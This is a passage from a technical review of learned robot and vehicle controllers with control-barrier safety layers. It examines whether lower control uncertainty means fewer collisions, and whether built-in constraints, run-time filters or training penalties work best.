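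The second imitation network must therefore have been much worse at avoiding obstacles, or its obstacles much harder to avoid. It stayed within 0.4 metres of the lane's centre on average, so it seems to have hardly swerved. The obstacles had the same range of sideways positions in both tests, so a badly trained network is the more likely explanation. Both papers seem to report only one trained network per design. If so, neither shows how much the crash rate would vary if the same design were retrained, and the imitation network's true disadvantage could be anywhere from small to very large.

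### On a real car

The only tests of these barrier layers on a full-size car come from the 2022 paper. Xiao and colleagues installed their networks in a Lexus RX 450H and drove it on a rural test track covered in snow and ice. Most of the obstacles were virtual, for safety. The researchers used satellite positioning accurate to about a centimetre to draw parked cars in the right place in the camera image, which was the networks' only input.

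With the lane barriers, the car was less likely to leave the road in sharp turns. In an earlier simulation of 1,000 runs without obstacles, the barriers also made it less likely to drift more than a metre from the lane's centre.

Xiao and colleagues describe two obstacle tests in detail. In one, the car avoided the obstacle with or without the barrier, but kept a greater distance with it. In the other, the network without a barrier failed to avoid the car in front, while the barrier corrected the command in time. The tyres slipped on the ice, and the barrier layer's model of the car does not include slip. After one manoeuvre, the car was slow to return to its lane even with the steering wheel fully turned. The paper presents these drives as side-by-side examples and gives no crash rates for the real car.

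## Does lower control uncertainty mean fewer safety violations?

Lower control uncertainty does not in general mean fewer safety violations. In the published tests, the controllers with the steadiest commands include some of the safest and some of the most dangerous. Xiao and colleagues criticise earlier safe controllers for producing unstable commands under noisy input, and they list stable output among ABNet's advantages, alongside its safety proof. Steady commands alone do not show that a controller is safe, because a controller that drives straight into the obstacle in every run is also steady.

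### What the metric measures

In the ABNet preprint, Xiao and colleagues run each controller 100 times and record its commands. For command i, with uᵢ,ₖ(t) as its value at time t in run k,

control uncertainty = the maximum over t of the standard deviation of uᵢ,ₖ(t) across all runs k

Suppose that two seconds into the test, half the runs steer left at 0.3 and half steer right at 0.3. The standard deviation at that moment is 0.3. The control uncertainty is then also 0.3, even if all the runs agree at every other moment.

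The metric compares runs with each other, so it doesn't measure how smooth any single run is. A controller that shakes the steering back and forth in exactly the same way in every run scores zero. Differences in timing do raise the score. If every run contains the same one-second steering pulse of 0.4, but the pulse comes a second later in half the runs, the control uncertainty is 0.2.

In the PoSafeNet paper, Wong and colleagues use the same name for a different quantity, the standard deviation across runs averaged over time. If the standard deviation is 0.7 for a tenth of the run and 0.1 for the rest, the ABNet metric gives 0.7 and the PoSafeNet metric gives 0.16. Figures from the two papers therefore can't be compared. Small differences within a paper also mean little, because a standard deviation estimated from 100 runs typically has an error of about 7%.

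A network can estimate from a single camera image how far off its own command might be, but neither quantity is an estimate of this kind. Measuring control uncertainty takes many complete runs, so a car on the road can't use it to decide whether to slow down.

### Noise, starting positions and manoeuvres

The runs in these tests differ in more than their sensor noise. In the ABNet driving test, the parked car stands at a random distance to the left or right of the lane's centre, and the controlled car can start up to half a metre off-centre. Call one combination of starting position and obstacle position a scene. The variance of a command at a given moment then splits into two parts:

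total variance = average variance within a scene + variance of the scenes' average commands

The spread in a controller's steering commands comes partly from sensor noise and partly from different scenes calling for different commands. If noise gives a spread of 0.05, and the car has to steer at +0.3 in half of the scenes and −0.3 in the other half, the total spread is √(0.05² + 0.3²), or 0.304. A perfect noise filter would lower it only to 0.300, while a controller that ignored obstacles and steered only in response to noise would lower it to 0.05.

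Starting positions have a similar effect. If the starting offset is equally likely to be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5 metres, its standard deviation is 0.29 metres. Even with perfect sensors, the first command then has a standard deviation of 0.14 if the controller steers back towards the centre by 0.5 for every metre of offset, and zero if it leaves the offset uncorrected.

Xiao and colleagues ran the driving test with and without heavy image noise, which gives a rough idea of how much of the metric comes from noise. When they added noise, BarrierNet's uncertainty in the first command rose only from 0.724 to 0.730, although its crash rate rose from 3% to 23%. If the noise simply added independent variation, it would account for less than 2% of the variance. The single imitation network's uncertainty rose from 0.443 to 0.529, but uncertainty fell for four of the nine controllers, including all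 three versions of ABNet. A good measure of sensitivity to noise would not behave like this, so most of the measured uncertainty in this test must have come from the scenes and the manoeuvres.

### What averaging can remove

ABNet's preprint calls the design a "natural noise filter" because it averages the commands of several heads. Suppose each of h equally weighted heads has an error with variance s², and the errors of any two heads have correlation r. The variance of the average contains h terms of s² and h(h − 1) terms of rs², all divided by h²:

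variance of the average = s²(r + (1 − r)/h)

If the heads' errors are independent, their correlation r is zero, and averaging ten heads cuts the standard deviation to 32% of a single head's value, s. If all heads make the same error, r is 1 and averaging doesn't reduce it. For values of r in between, the standard deviation can't fall below s√r, however many heads are averaged.

In the obstacle test, steering uncertainty was 0.074 for BarrierNet and 0.049 for ABNet with 10 jointly trained heads. It was still 0.049 with 100 heads, so nearly all the benefit of averaging came from the first ten. If the heads' errors had been independent, uncertainty would have fallen to 0.023 with 10 heads and 0.007 with 100. If BarrierNet is treated as a typical single head, the 10-head result implies a correlation of about 0.38 between the heads' errors. At that correlation, the formula gives 0.046 for 100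 heads, which a test with 100 runs can't distinguish from 0.049.

The correlation arises because every head in this test had the same starting position, goal and noisy input. Xiao and colleagues expect a large number of heads to give stable output if the heads have different observations, but here averaging can remove only the differences in how the heads respond to the same input. It can't remove the variation caused by the starting position and goal.

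Unequal weights would have a similar effect. With weights wₖ, the term 1/h in the formula becomes the sum of the squared weights. If one of ten heads has a weight of 0.6 and the others share the rest equally, that sum is 0.38, and the result is about as steady as an average of two or three equally weighted heads. Xiao and colleagues don't report the weights that ABNet learned.

The formula doesn't fit the results for acceleration uncertainty, which fell from 0.047 for BarrierNet to 0.030 with 10 heads and 0.013 with 100. By the same calculation, the 10-head result implies a correlation of 0.34, which would put the lower limit at 0.027. The 100-head result is well below that limit. The 100-head network was trained separately from the 10-head network, so it may have learned a different way of braking.

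Averaging does not remove mistakes that all the heads share, whatever the correlation. If every head steers 0.2 too little in front of an obstacle, the average is also 0.2 too little.

### The average distance matters first

Take the closest distance between robot and obstacle in each run, counted as negative if the robot enters the obstacle. Suppose these distances follow a normal distribution. The share of runs with a violation then depends on both the mean and the spread:

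| Mean closest distance | Violations with a spread of 1 | Violations with a spread of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 16% | 2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | 84% | 98% |

Halving the spread prevents most violations if the average run is safe. If the average run ends inside the obstacle, most of the runs that would have stayed out by chance now end inside too, though the worst violations become milder. For example, when the average run ends 1 unit inside, the share of runs that go more than 2.5 units inside falls from 7% to 0.1%.

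In the ABNet obstacle test, Monte Carlo dropout had lower steering uncertainty than the single imitation network (0.041 against 0.063) but may have entered the obstacle in more runs. Its worst run went much less far into the obstacle, but the average run of both controllers ended inside. If the runs were normally distributed with the reported means and spreads, 79% of the single network's runs and 95% of dropout's would have ended inside the obstacle. These percentages are rough, because dropout's worst run is closer to its average than a normal distribution would predict.

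The example also assumes that steadier commands lead to steadier distances, but whether they do depends on how long the errors last. A robot might set its velocity ten times per second, with a spread of 0.3 metres per second across runs. If the error is new and independent at each step, the robot's position has a spread of 0.3 metres after ten seconds. If each run keeps the same error throughout, the spread is 3 metres, even though the control uncertainty is still 0.3 metres per second.

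With a working safety layer, the robot stays out of the obstacle whether its permitted commands vary a little or a lot.

### ABNet's tests

The table gives the control uncertainty in the two ABNet tests without cameras. Of the nine controllers, only the three without a barrier entered the obstacle, and they did so in both tests.

| Controller | Barrier | Obstacle test: steering, acceleration | Arm test: joint 1, joint 2 |
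|---|---|---|---|
| Single imitation network | no | 0.063, 0.049 | 0.013, 0.009 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | no | 0.041, 0.026 | 0.008, 0.005 |
| Deep ensemble | no | 0.032, 0.020 | 0.007, 0.005 |
| DFB | yes | 0.062, 0.052 | 0.019, 0.018 |
| BarrierNet | yes | 0.074, 0.047 | 0.010, 0.009 |
| BarrierNet-UP | yes | 0.054, 0.028 | 0.005, 0.005 |
| ABNet, 10 heads trained separately | yes | 0.065, 0.027 | 0.006, 0.005 |
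| ABNet, 10 heads trained together | yes | 0.049, 0.030 | 0.008, 0.007 |
| ABNet, 100 heads trained together | yes | 0.049, 0.013 | 0.005, 0.004 |

The deep ensemble had the lowest steering uncertainty in the obstacle test and the worst safety margin of all nine controllers. On the arm, DFB had the highest uncertainty and the largest margin. Averaging made the commands steadier whether or not the controller had a barrier, but only the controllers with a barrier stayed out of the obstacle.

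Among the five controllers with learned gains in the obstacle test, those with lower steering uncertainty kept a larger safety margin, from 5.0 for BarrierNet up to 10.1 and 12.6 for the jointly trained ABNets. This favours the claim, but none of the five had any safety violations, so the result doesn't show that lower uncertainty reduces them. The pattern also doesn't appear in the arm test or for uncertainty in the acceleration command.

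The barrier layer can lower or raise control uncertainty. Suppose a vehicle has to brake at 2 or more, and the proposed braking across runs averages 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The layer raises 84% of the proposals to exactly 2, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.13. Learned gains that change sharply with noisy input can increase the variation instead, which may be why BarrierNet's steering varied more than that of the single imitation network.

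In the driving test, ABNet seems to clearly support the claim. Its three versions had first-command uncertainties of 0.130 to 0.172 and no crashes. The other controllers all crashed in some runs and had higher uncertainties: 0.429 to 0.443 for the imitation controllers, 0.513 for DFB, 0.724 for BarrierNet, and 0.726 for BarrierNet-UP. Even in this test, though, lower uncertainty did not always mean fewer crashes, since BarrierNet had higher uncertainty than the imitation controllers but crashed slightly less often.

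It is also unclear whether the first command is steering or acceleration. Xiao and colleagues define it as steering but label it acceleration in the caption for the results with noise. The caption fits the numbers better. DFB braked hard and got stuck in most runs but drove past the obstacle in others, so its acceleration should have varied a great deal. Its uncertainty was 0.513 in the first command and only 0.125 in the second, the lowest of any controller. If the first command is acceleration, ABNet's low uncertainty there mainly reflects that it seldom braked hard. Its steering uncertainty would then be 0.256 to 0.316, higher than the roughly 0.22 of the imitation networks that crashed.

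### PoSafeNet's tests

Wong and colleagues' driving test contradicts the claim that lower control uncertainty means fewer safety violations. The table is sorted by first-command uncertainty and includes two extra versions of PoSafeNet, each with one fixed sequence of projections.

| Controller | First command | Second command | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BarrierNet, with lane constraint | 0.038 | 0.406 | 100% |
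| ABNet, with lane constraint | 0.099 | 0.651 | 75% |
| PoSafeNet, lane ranked above obstacle | 0.108 | 0.742 | 59% |
| Single imitation network | 0.134 | 0.413 | 85% |
| PoSafeNet, averaging heads | 0.287 | 0.387 | 0% |
| DFB, without lane constraint | 0.288 | 0.548 | 0% |
| DFB, with lane constraint | 0.290 | 0.542 | 0% |
| PoSafeNet, selecting one head | 0.345 | 0.456 | 0% |
| BarrierNet, without lane constraint | 0.384 | 0.558 | 0% |
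| ABNet, without lane constraint | 0.401 | 0.423 | 0% |
| PoSafeNet, obstacle ranked above lane | 0.412 | 0.641 | 0% |

Every controller with uncertainty below 0.14 in the first command crashed in most of its runs, and every controller above 0.28 avoided all collisions. In the main comparison, which leaves out the two extra versions, the crash-free controllers had uncertainties between 0.287 and 0.401. Uncertainty in the second command does not separate the controllers that crashed from those that didn't.

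The first command in this test is probably steering, as Wong and colleagues describe it, although their equations of motion apply it to the speed. The four controllers with the lowest uncertainty values also had average rotation rates of 0.07 or less, against 0.14 to 0.80 for the others. Their steering was consistent because they hardly steered, even though there were obstacles in their way. A controller that avoids randomly placed obstacles has to steer differently from run to run.

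The two extra versions of PoSafeNet come closest to a controlled comparison because they use the same constraints and differ only in how they rank them. Ranking the obstacle above the lane edges ended the crashes but raised first-command uncertainty from 0.108 to 0.412.

Early crashes may exaggerate the pattern. A run can end at a collision, so a car that hits the first of two obstacles never has to steer around the second, and straight driving makes up a larger share of its average.

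In the test with three round obstacles, ABNet had the lowest uncertainty in the first command (0.102) and BarrierNet without slack had the lowest in the second (0.113). But both entered obstacles, and their quadratic programs stayed solvable in fewer than half of the runs. The controllers that stayed outside the obstacles had uncertainties of 0.132 to 0.152 in the first command and 0.132 to 0.185 in the second. These differences are hard to interpret because Wong and colleagues don't say how they treated the commands of failed runs. The imitation network's values of 4.87 and 20.98 probably come from the few runs in which it went far off course.

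### Uncertainty as a warning

A network's estimate of its own uncertainty is available while the robot is moving, so it can be useful for safety in a way that control uncertainty can't. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, as when a network trained on dry roads is used in snow. Differences between the outputs of several networks trained from different starting weights can indicate this kind. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input, which more training data would not remove. A network can represent it by predicting a range instead of a single value.

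In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018) extracted uncertainty estimates from driving networks in real time and, with two network designs, used them to predict crashes up to five seconds ahead. At 10 metres per second, a car travels 50 metres in five seconds, which is enough for it to stop or for a driver to take over. A follow-up, *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2019), used Bayesian neural networks, whose weights are modelled as uncertain, and argued that a safety guarantee has to account for both weight uncertainty and sensor noise.

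These results compare different moments in one controller's driving. They support slowing down when the uncertainty estimate rises, but they don't imply that a controller with low estimates is safer than one with high estimates. A network whose estimate is always zero, for example, never gives a warning.

BarrierNet-UP merges commands with a method from *Learning Stability Attention in Vision-Based End-to-End Driving Policies*, a 2023 paper by Wang, Xiao and colleagues. The method places a bell curve around each command and sets the curves' width with a standard formula called Scott's rule. In the ABNet obstacle test, the method lowered steering uncertainty from BarrierNet's 0.074 to 0.054. It brought no clear benefit in the driving test. With noisy images, first-command uncertainty was 0.747, compared with 0.730 for BarrierNet, and the two crashed about equally often.

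### Uncertainty as a reason for caution

A controller can also use uncertainty to decide whether to use a proposed gain. Kim, Kee and Panagou (2024), in *Learning to Refine Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions*, trained several networks to predict what would happen with a given pair of gains. At each step, the controller evaluates many pairs close to the current one. It discards those with uncertain or risky predictions and, from the rest, picks the pair with the least predicted time spent moving slowly or standing still.

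With adaptive gains, their simulated robot reached its goal without a collision in all 108 runs in each of two environments. With low fixed gains, it collided in 10% of the runs in one environment and 32% in the other, partly because it sometimes started too fast to be in the set of states where these gains guarantee safety. With high fixed gains, it collided in every run. Adapting the gains also made the robot faster. In the simpler environment, it took an average of 26 seconds to reach the goal, compared with 54 seconds in the successful runs with low gains.

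Kim, Kee and Panagou (2025), in *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, extended the method to other robots and to scenes with up to 60 obstacles. Four networks predict a risk score for each pair of gains, and the pair has to pass two checks:

1. The networks must roughly agree. The researchers set the limit on disagreement using 200,000 simulated runs, so that at least 95% of new runs of the same kind should stay below it.
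2. The average of the worst 1% of predicted risk scores must stay below a threshold, even according to the most pessimistic network.

For a normally distributed prediction with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of the worst 1% is μ + 2.67σ. If the threshold is 1, gains with a predicted risk of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 score 0.77 and pass. Gains with a lower predicted risk of 0.3 but a standard deviation of 0.3 score 1.10 and fail. A predicted risk of 1.1 also fails, even with a very small standard deviation. The check uses both the mean and the spread of the predicted risk, which a comparison based on control uncertainty alone does not.

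In 1,000 simulated runs with each of four robots, the adaptive controller never collided and reached the goal in 93% to 99.7% of runs. BarrierNet collided in 65.9% of runs with a planar robot like the one in the ABNet test. This doesn't show that the uncertainty checks made the difference. Kim and colleagues trained BarrierNet with slack variables and without hard limits on its commands, then imposed the limits in the test. BarrierNet also considered only the five nearest obstacles. Kim and colleagues didn't test their own method without the checks, and predicting the consequences of each gain over a longer period may explain much of the improvement.

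The checks also provide only limited guarantees. The 95% figure limits how often the controller rejects familiar situations, but it doesn't ensure that the controller recognises unfamiliar ones, because four networks can agree on a wrong prediction. The limit on risk holds only if the networks' predictions are right. When no gains pass the checks, the controller gradually lowers the current ones, but Kim and colleagues state that this fallback has no safety guarantee.

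The method works by adapting the robot's behaviour to the situation. In one simulation, an aircraft kept its gains low while it was flying fast towards an obstacle and raised them once it had slowed down. It landed after about 10 seconds. With low fixed gains it took 13.5 seconds, and with high fixed gains it collided. Across a range of starting speeds, such a controller could easily have higher control uncertainty than one with fixed gains.

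### The missing experiment

None of these tests varies the number of heads and the barrier independently while keeping everything else the same. The ABNet preprint comes closest, but its ensemble seems to include badly trained members, and dropout averages random versions of one network rather than separate heads.

A better experiment would train networks with 1, 10 and 100 heads, each with and without the barrier, on the same data and with the same averaging. Training each of the six designs several times would show how much the results vary between training runs. The tests should repeat each scene with different noise to separate the spread within a scene from the spread between scenes. All designs should face the same scenes and noise, as in Kim and colleagues' tests. Comparing heads given identical noise with heads given independent noise would show how much of the correlation comes from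 their shared input.

The main results would be the share of runs with a violation and the mean and spread of the closest distance. Each design needs more than 400 runs to reliably distinguish a 10% violation rate from a 5% rate. If steadier commands prevent violations on their own, adding heads should reduce violations even without a barrier, at least in scenes where the average run is safe.

A further test could address the claim directly by adding random variation to ABNet's proposed commands just before the safety layer, while still giving that layer the true state and the same gains. This would raise control uncertainty without changing the barrier. If violations also rose, lower control uncertainty would matter even with a barrier in place; otherwise, ABNet's safety in these tests would come from the barrier.

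## Is it better to build the constraint in, add a filter, or penalise violations in training?

In studies that compare the options directly, a run-time constraint prevents most violations whether or not the network was trained through it. Training through the constraint mainly helps the robot do its task well. Penalties in training leave more violations, and the best method without a run-time constraint was still unsafe in 1% of simulated racing runs. Most tests so far compare a network trained through a barrier layer with one that has no barrier. They can't show whether the training mattered, because a filter added afterwards enforces the same condition.

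### The same constraint, added or built in

A filter and a trained layer can solve the same quadratic program, so they need about the same time per command. They differ only in the network that feeds the program. Yang and colleagues compared the two on cruise control, where a car follows a slower one, and on a task in which two aircraft must keep their distance. They trained one network with a penalty for violations, then ran it with and without a filter. They trained two others through a safety layer. The table gives the average cost (lower is better) over five starting states.

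| Controller | Safe | Cost, cruise control | Cost, aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised network | no | 640 | 712 |
| Same network with a filter | yes | 818 | 2,558 |
| Trained through a quadratic program | yes | 258 | 1,901 |
| Trained through the gauge map | yes | 271 | 2,158 |

In cruise control, the filtered network's cost was three times that of the network trained through the program, but about two-thirds of this gap existed before the filter was added. An unconstrained network should achieve a cost at least as low as a constrained one, so the unfiltered network's cost of 640 suggests that its training went badly.

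The aircraft test is clearer evidence against the filter. Adding the filter raised the cost from 712 to 2,558, and training through the quadratic program lowered it to 1,901. Some of the increase is unavoidable, since a model predictive controller that stayed safe had a cost of 1,347. That controller took 44 seconds to compute, compared with 1.3 seconds for either network with a quadratic program.

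In *ActSafeGuard*, Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison on π0.5, the vision-language-action model from the manipulation tests. Their constraints limit the robot's joint angles and speeds and don't involve obstacles. The model builds each sequence of actions in several rounds, and the layer shortens any change that would cross a limit so that the change stops exactly at the limit.

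On four simulated two-armed tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 81.5% of runs when trained through this layer. With ordinary training, it succeeded in 76.3% when a projection corrected each round and 76.8% when the researchers clipped the finished sequence. A second model, Fast-WAM, succeeded in 83.0% of runs when trained through the layer, 75.5% with the projection and 81.8% with clipping. Training through the layer therefore raised task success by 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. It did not improve safety, because all of these controllers stayed within the limits at every step.

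In another test in the same paper, Ma and colleagues kept the layer active during training but blocked the gradient through the factor that shortens each change. Success at placing a shoe fell from 98% to 3%, while success at placing a cup, with limits on the joint angles only, fell from 97% to 95%. The ordinarily trained π0.5 placed the shoe in 84% to 90% of runs with corrections added afterwards, so the 3% does not show how a filter would perform. Training with a layer whose gradient is wrong can evidently be much worse than leaving the layer out of training.

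### How much comes from the gain?

A trained layer also often differs from a filter in that it learns its gain. Zhao and colleagues tested CAffNet-Lite on a robot that sets its own velocity and has to reach a goal past three obstacles. CAffNet-Lite finds its safe command by trying sets of constraints. The filters in this test correct a hand-written controller that heads straight for the goal, and two of them can also adjust their gain while the robot moves.

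| Controller | Gain | Cost | Violations | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 0.1 | 1,095 | 0% | 14.5 s |
| Filter | 10 | 379 | 0% | 13.6 s |
| Filter, adjustable gain | starts from 0.1 | 574 | 0% | 13.3 s |
| Filter, adjustable gain | starts from 10 | 379 | 0% | 14.0 s |
| Penalised network | learned | 19,000,000 | 2.7% | 0.4 s |
| HardNet | learned | 502,000 | 3.0% | 7.0 s |
| CAffNet-Lite | learned | 226 | 0% | 11.3 s |

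Raising the filter's fixed gain from 0.1 to 10 cut its cost by 716, and CAffNet-Lite's cost was another 153 lower. A poorly chosen gain therefore raised the cost more than the lack of joint training did. Zhao and colleagues tried only two fixed gains, and this robot is passively safe, so a still higher gain might have narrowed the gap further. CAffNet-Lite's cost also varied a good deal across its five training runs, with a standard deviation of 95.

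HardNet broke its constraints because it had far more of them than its two-component command allows. The huge costs of HardNet and the penalised network are hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues define cost as the squared difference from the hand-written controller's command, but commands limited to 1 in each direction can't differ by that much. Only the safe controllers' costs are worth comparing.

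CAffNet-Lite used about 17% less computing time than the filter at a gain of 10, a smaller saving than its design might suggest. In a second test, on an aircraft with a three-component command, it met every constraint and ran faster than the original CAffNet, but had a higher cost after the same amount of training.

### A filter can lead a policy astray

A filter can push a robot into states that the demonstrations don't cover, as in the manipulation tests. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, measured this effect on diffusion policies, which turn random noise into a short sequence of actions. A real robot arm had to sort blocks while a person reached into its workspace.

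The arm completed the task in 43% of runs with a barrier filter and in 80% with a braking filter, which only slows or stops the arm along its planned path. Without a filter, the policy succeeded in 77% of runs but broke the safety rule in 67% of time steps. Recordings of the gripper's position show that the barrier filter moved it out of the region covered by the demonstrations, and the policy often failed to recover from there. In three simulated tasks, average success was 4% with the barrier filter, 69% with the braking filter, and 70% with the same motion planning but no filter.

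Braking works well here because Römer and colleagues gave the policy camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so a slow arm looks much like a fast one to the policy. Braking suits hazards that go away by themselves, such as a person's hand. If a fixed object blocks the path, the arm waits indefinitely.

A barrier filter can also act too late. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the penalised network steered into a gap between obstacles, and the filter prevented a collision but left it stuck there. CAffNet went around the gap. Zhao and colleagues write that the filtered network generally got stuck more often, but they give no counts.

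### Filters built from learned models

The quality of a filter also depends on the model it uses. Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, learned that model from data, along with a barrier function and a controller that imitates a planner. To train the barrier, they simulated 22 emergency manoeuvres from each sampled state and counted the state as safe only if at least one kept the vehicle clear for 1.5 seconds. This test matters most at high speed. Of the states outside an obstacle, 4.4% failed it above 4 metres per second, compared with 0.3% below 1 metre per second.

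The quadratic program chooses how fast the command should change, and the controller adds up these changes over time, which explains the word "integral". The actuator limits are strict, but slack variables can relax the barrier conditions. The program therefore always has a solution, but it can't guarantee that the car avoids every obstacle.

The filter's test used a simulated race car on 200 cluttered tracks that hadn't been used for tuning. At each step, the planner simulates 50 random command sequences and combines them, giving more weight to the better ones. The table gives the number of runs at a target speed of 4 metres per second.

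| Controller | Finished | Unsafe | Stalled or out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 168 | 12 | 20 |
| Planner with a hand-designed barrier filter | 55 | 70 | 75 |
| Planner with the learned filter | 169 | 0 | 31 |
| Learned controller with the learned filter | 155 | 1 | 44 |

The learned filter removed all 12 of the planner's unsafe runs. The number of finished runs hardly changed, so the filter mostly replaced crashes with stalls. The learned controller, which had trained on an empty track, had one unsafe run with the filter. Vamsi and colleagues don't report how that controller drove without the filter, so these results don't show how much the filter helped it.

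The hand-designed filter made the planner almost six times as likely to crash or leave the track. It used a simpler model of the car, without tyre slip or motor delay, so it enforced a condition that didn't fit the car's real motion. At 6 metres per second, the front tyres lose their grip and even the learned filter steers the car into the wall.

### What a penalty leaves behind

A squared penalty in training leaves a shortfall for the same reason a slack variable does. If a vehicle has to brake at 2 but the expert it imitates didn't brake in that state, no finite penalty weight makes the network brake at the full 2. A higher weight brings it closer but requires smaller training steps, which slows learning.

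*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli) avoids this compromise by alternating two kinds of training step. One step moves the network's commands towards the expert's. Then up to eight steps move them towards the nearest safe commands, which a safety filter recomputes before each of these steps. After training, the network runs without the filter.

The method was tested on a simulated race car using DAgger, a procedure in which the expert labels the states the network reaches. Each run lasted up to 12 laps.

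| Training method | Runs with a violation | Lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Imitation of an expert with a safety filter | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Penalty, weight 0.1 | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Penalty, weight 10 | 20.7% | 5.209 s |
| Alternating steps, weight 10 | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

Raising the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 10 made the car slower and less safe. With alternating steps, the weight hardly affected lap times, and violations became rare once it was high enough. The expert left the track or turned the wrong way in 26% of its runs. A run-time filter reduced this to zero, with laps of 5.219 seconds. The filter was safer than any of the trained networks, but the car was about 1.5% slower than with the best of them.

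The improvement unexpectedly came from the training data. The filter changed only 6% to 7.5% of the commands it checked, and Cao and Borrelli found that their convergence proof doesn't apply when corrections are so rare. They then trained new networks by plain imitation on the data from earlier runs. Networks trained on data from a run with alternating steps had violations in 3.6% of test runs, compared with 31% for those trained on data from a plain run. The safety steps had made the original network visit better states, so the expert's labels for those states were safer too. This effect is absent with a fixed set of recordings, so the method might help much less there.

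Training on safe demonstrations doesn't replace a constraint either, as the imitation of the filtered expert shows. Ma and colleagues set their joint limits at the most extreme values in the demonstrations, so every demonstration obeyed them. After ordinary training on this data, π0.5 stayed within the position limits in 51% of steps and Fast-WAM in 23%.

Kim compared a penalty and a filter in every combination. A simulated robot learned by reinforcement, which means by trial and error with rewards, to cross a crowd of moving obstacles. One version lost reward whenever it broke the barrier condition. With 20 obstacles and 500 runs per controller, the collision rates were:

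| | Without a filter | With a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 19.4% | 10.8% |
| Reward with a barrier penalty | 15.6% | 9.8% |

The filter cut collisions by 8.6 percentage points, far more than chance would explain. The penalty's effect was 3.8 points without the filter and 1 point with it, and differences of that size could be due to chance in samples of 500. Even with both, the robot collided in about one run in ten. Kim attributes the remaining collisions to constraints that conflict when the robot's speed is limited, and to the time between control steps.

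Joint training can rely on penalties. Vamsi and colleagues compared their filter with SABLAS, an earlier method that trains a controller and a barrier function together and penalises commands beyond the actuator limits. SABLAS reached its goal more often (89% against 71%), but kept its commands within the limits in only 53% of episodes, against 100% for the filter. The exact figure is 53.38%, which can't be a share of the 100 episodes they describe, so it may count something else. This is evidence against penalties, but not against layers such as BarrierNet, which enforce the limits exactly. Some of SABLAS's successes may depend on commands that a real actuator couldn't carry out.

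### A layer can hide a poor policy

Training with a built-in layer doesn't stop the network from proposing commands that the layer blocks. The trained controller then depends on constant correction, and it fails badly if the layer receives a wrong position or if no command satisfies the layer's constraints.

*SEA-Nav* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counters this with an extra loss that grows with the difference between the proposed and the corrected command. The team used reinforcement learning to train a four-legged robot to cross cluttered rooms. The controller's safety layer merges 41 laser distance readings into one constraint and corrects the command with a formula. In the hardest simulated rooms, the robot collided in 5.0% of runs with the layer and 11.7% without it. No version used the layer only as a filter, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction came from training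 with it.

Their layer also corrects too little. Between two walls, the command can have almost no effect on the merged constraint, and the usual formula would then divide by a number close to zero. Chen and colleagues prevent this by adding 1 to the denominator. But elsewhere the original denominator is at most about 1, so the layer makes at most about half the correction needed. If the robot heads for a wall at 1.5 metres per second and the limit is 0.5, the layer slows it only to about 1. Chen and colleagues say the layer can't guarantee zero collisions, which they attribute to time steps and sensor noise.

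In reinforcement learning, a robot can adapt to a filter without gradients passing through it, because the robot experiences the results of the filter's corrections. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that training under a filter doesn't reduce final performance if the filter is permissive enough. In tests on two tasks with five training runs each, the filter also prevented every violation during training. A network that imitates fixed recordings doesn't get feedback from the corrections, so it benefits more from a layer that passes gradients.

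### Which method suits which robot

When the designer knows the dynamics and can retrain the network, a built-in layer is the best choice. It takes no more computation at run time than a filter that solves the same optimization problem, and it usually does the task better. A well-tuned filter is a reasonable first step, because a good gain may provide much of the improvement. If the dynamics are uncertain, improving the model matters more than choosing between a layer and a filter, as was the case with the hand-designed racing filter.

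Having many constraints favours a filter, because training through a large quadratic program is slow. At run time, a quadratic program can handle hundreds of constraints, as the whole-arm filter on π0.5 did. The harder problem is that constraints may conflict, and neither a built-in layer nor a filter solves this by itself. The designer has to decide in advance which constraints may be relaxed and what the robot does when no allowed command exists.

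A filter is the only option for a large model that the designer can't retrain. If the hazards are people or objects that will soon move away, braking along the planned path interferes with the model least. Fixed obstacles require a detour, so it helps to correct the whole sequence of actions while the model is generating it, if the designer has access to that process.

If training is the bottleneck, a filter avoids most of the extra computation. In Yang and colleagues' aircraft test, one pass through the data took 0.24 seconds for the penalised network and 133 seconds for the network with a quadratic program. If the robot's own processor is the bottleneck, a single constraint needs only the projection formula, which takes almost no time to compute. Alternating training steps make sense when the processor can't handle even that formula, or when the safety check is too slow to run on the robot.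 Cao and Borrelli still recommend a run-time filter as a fallback, because their guarantees cover only the states in the training data.
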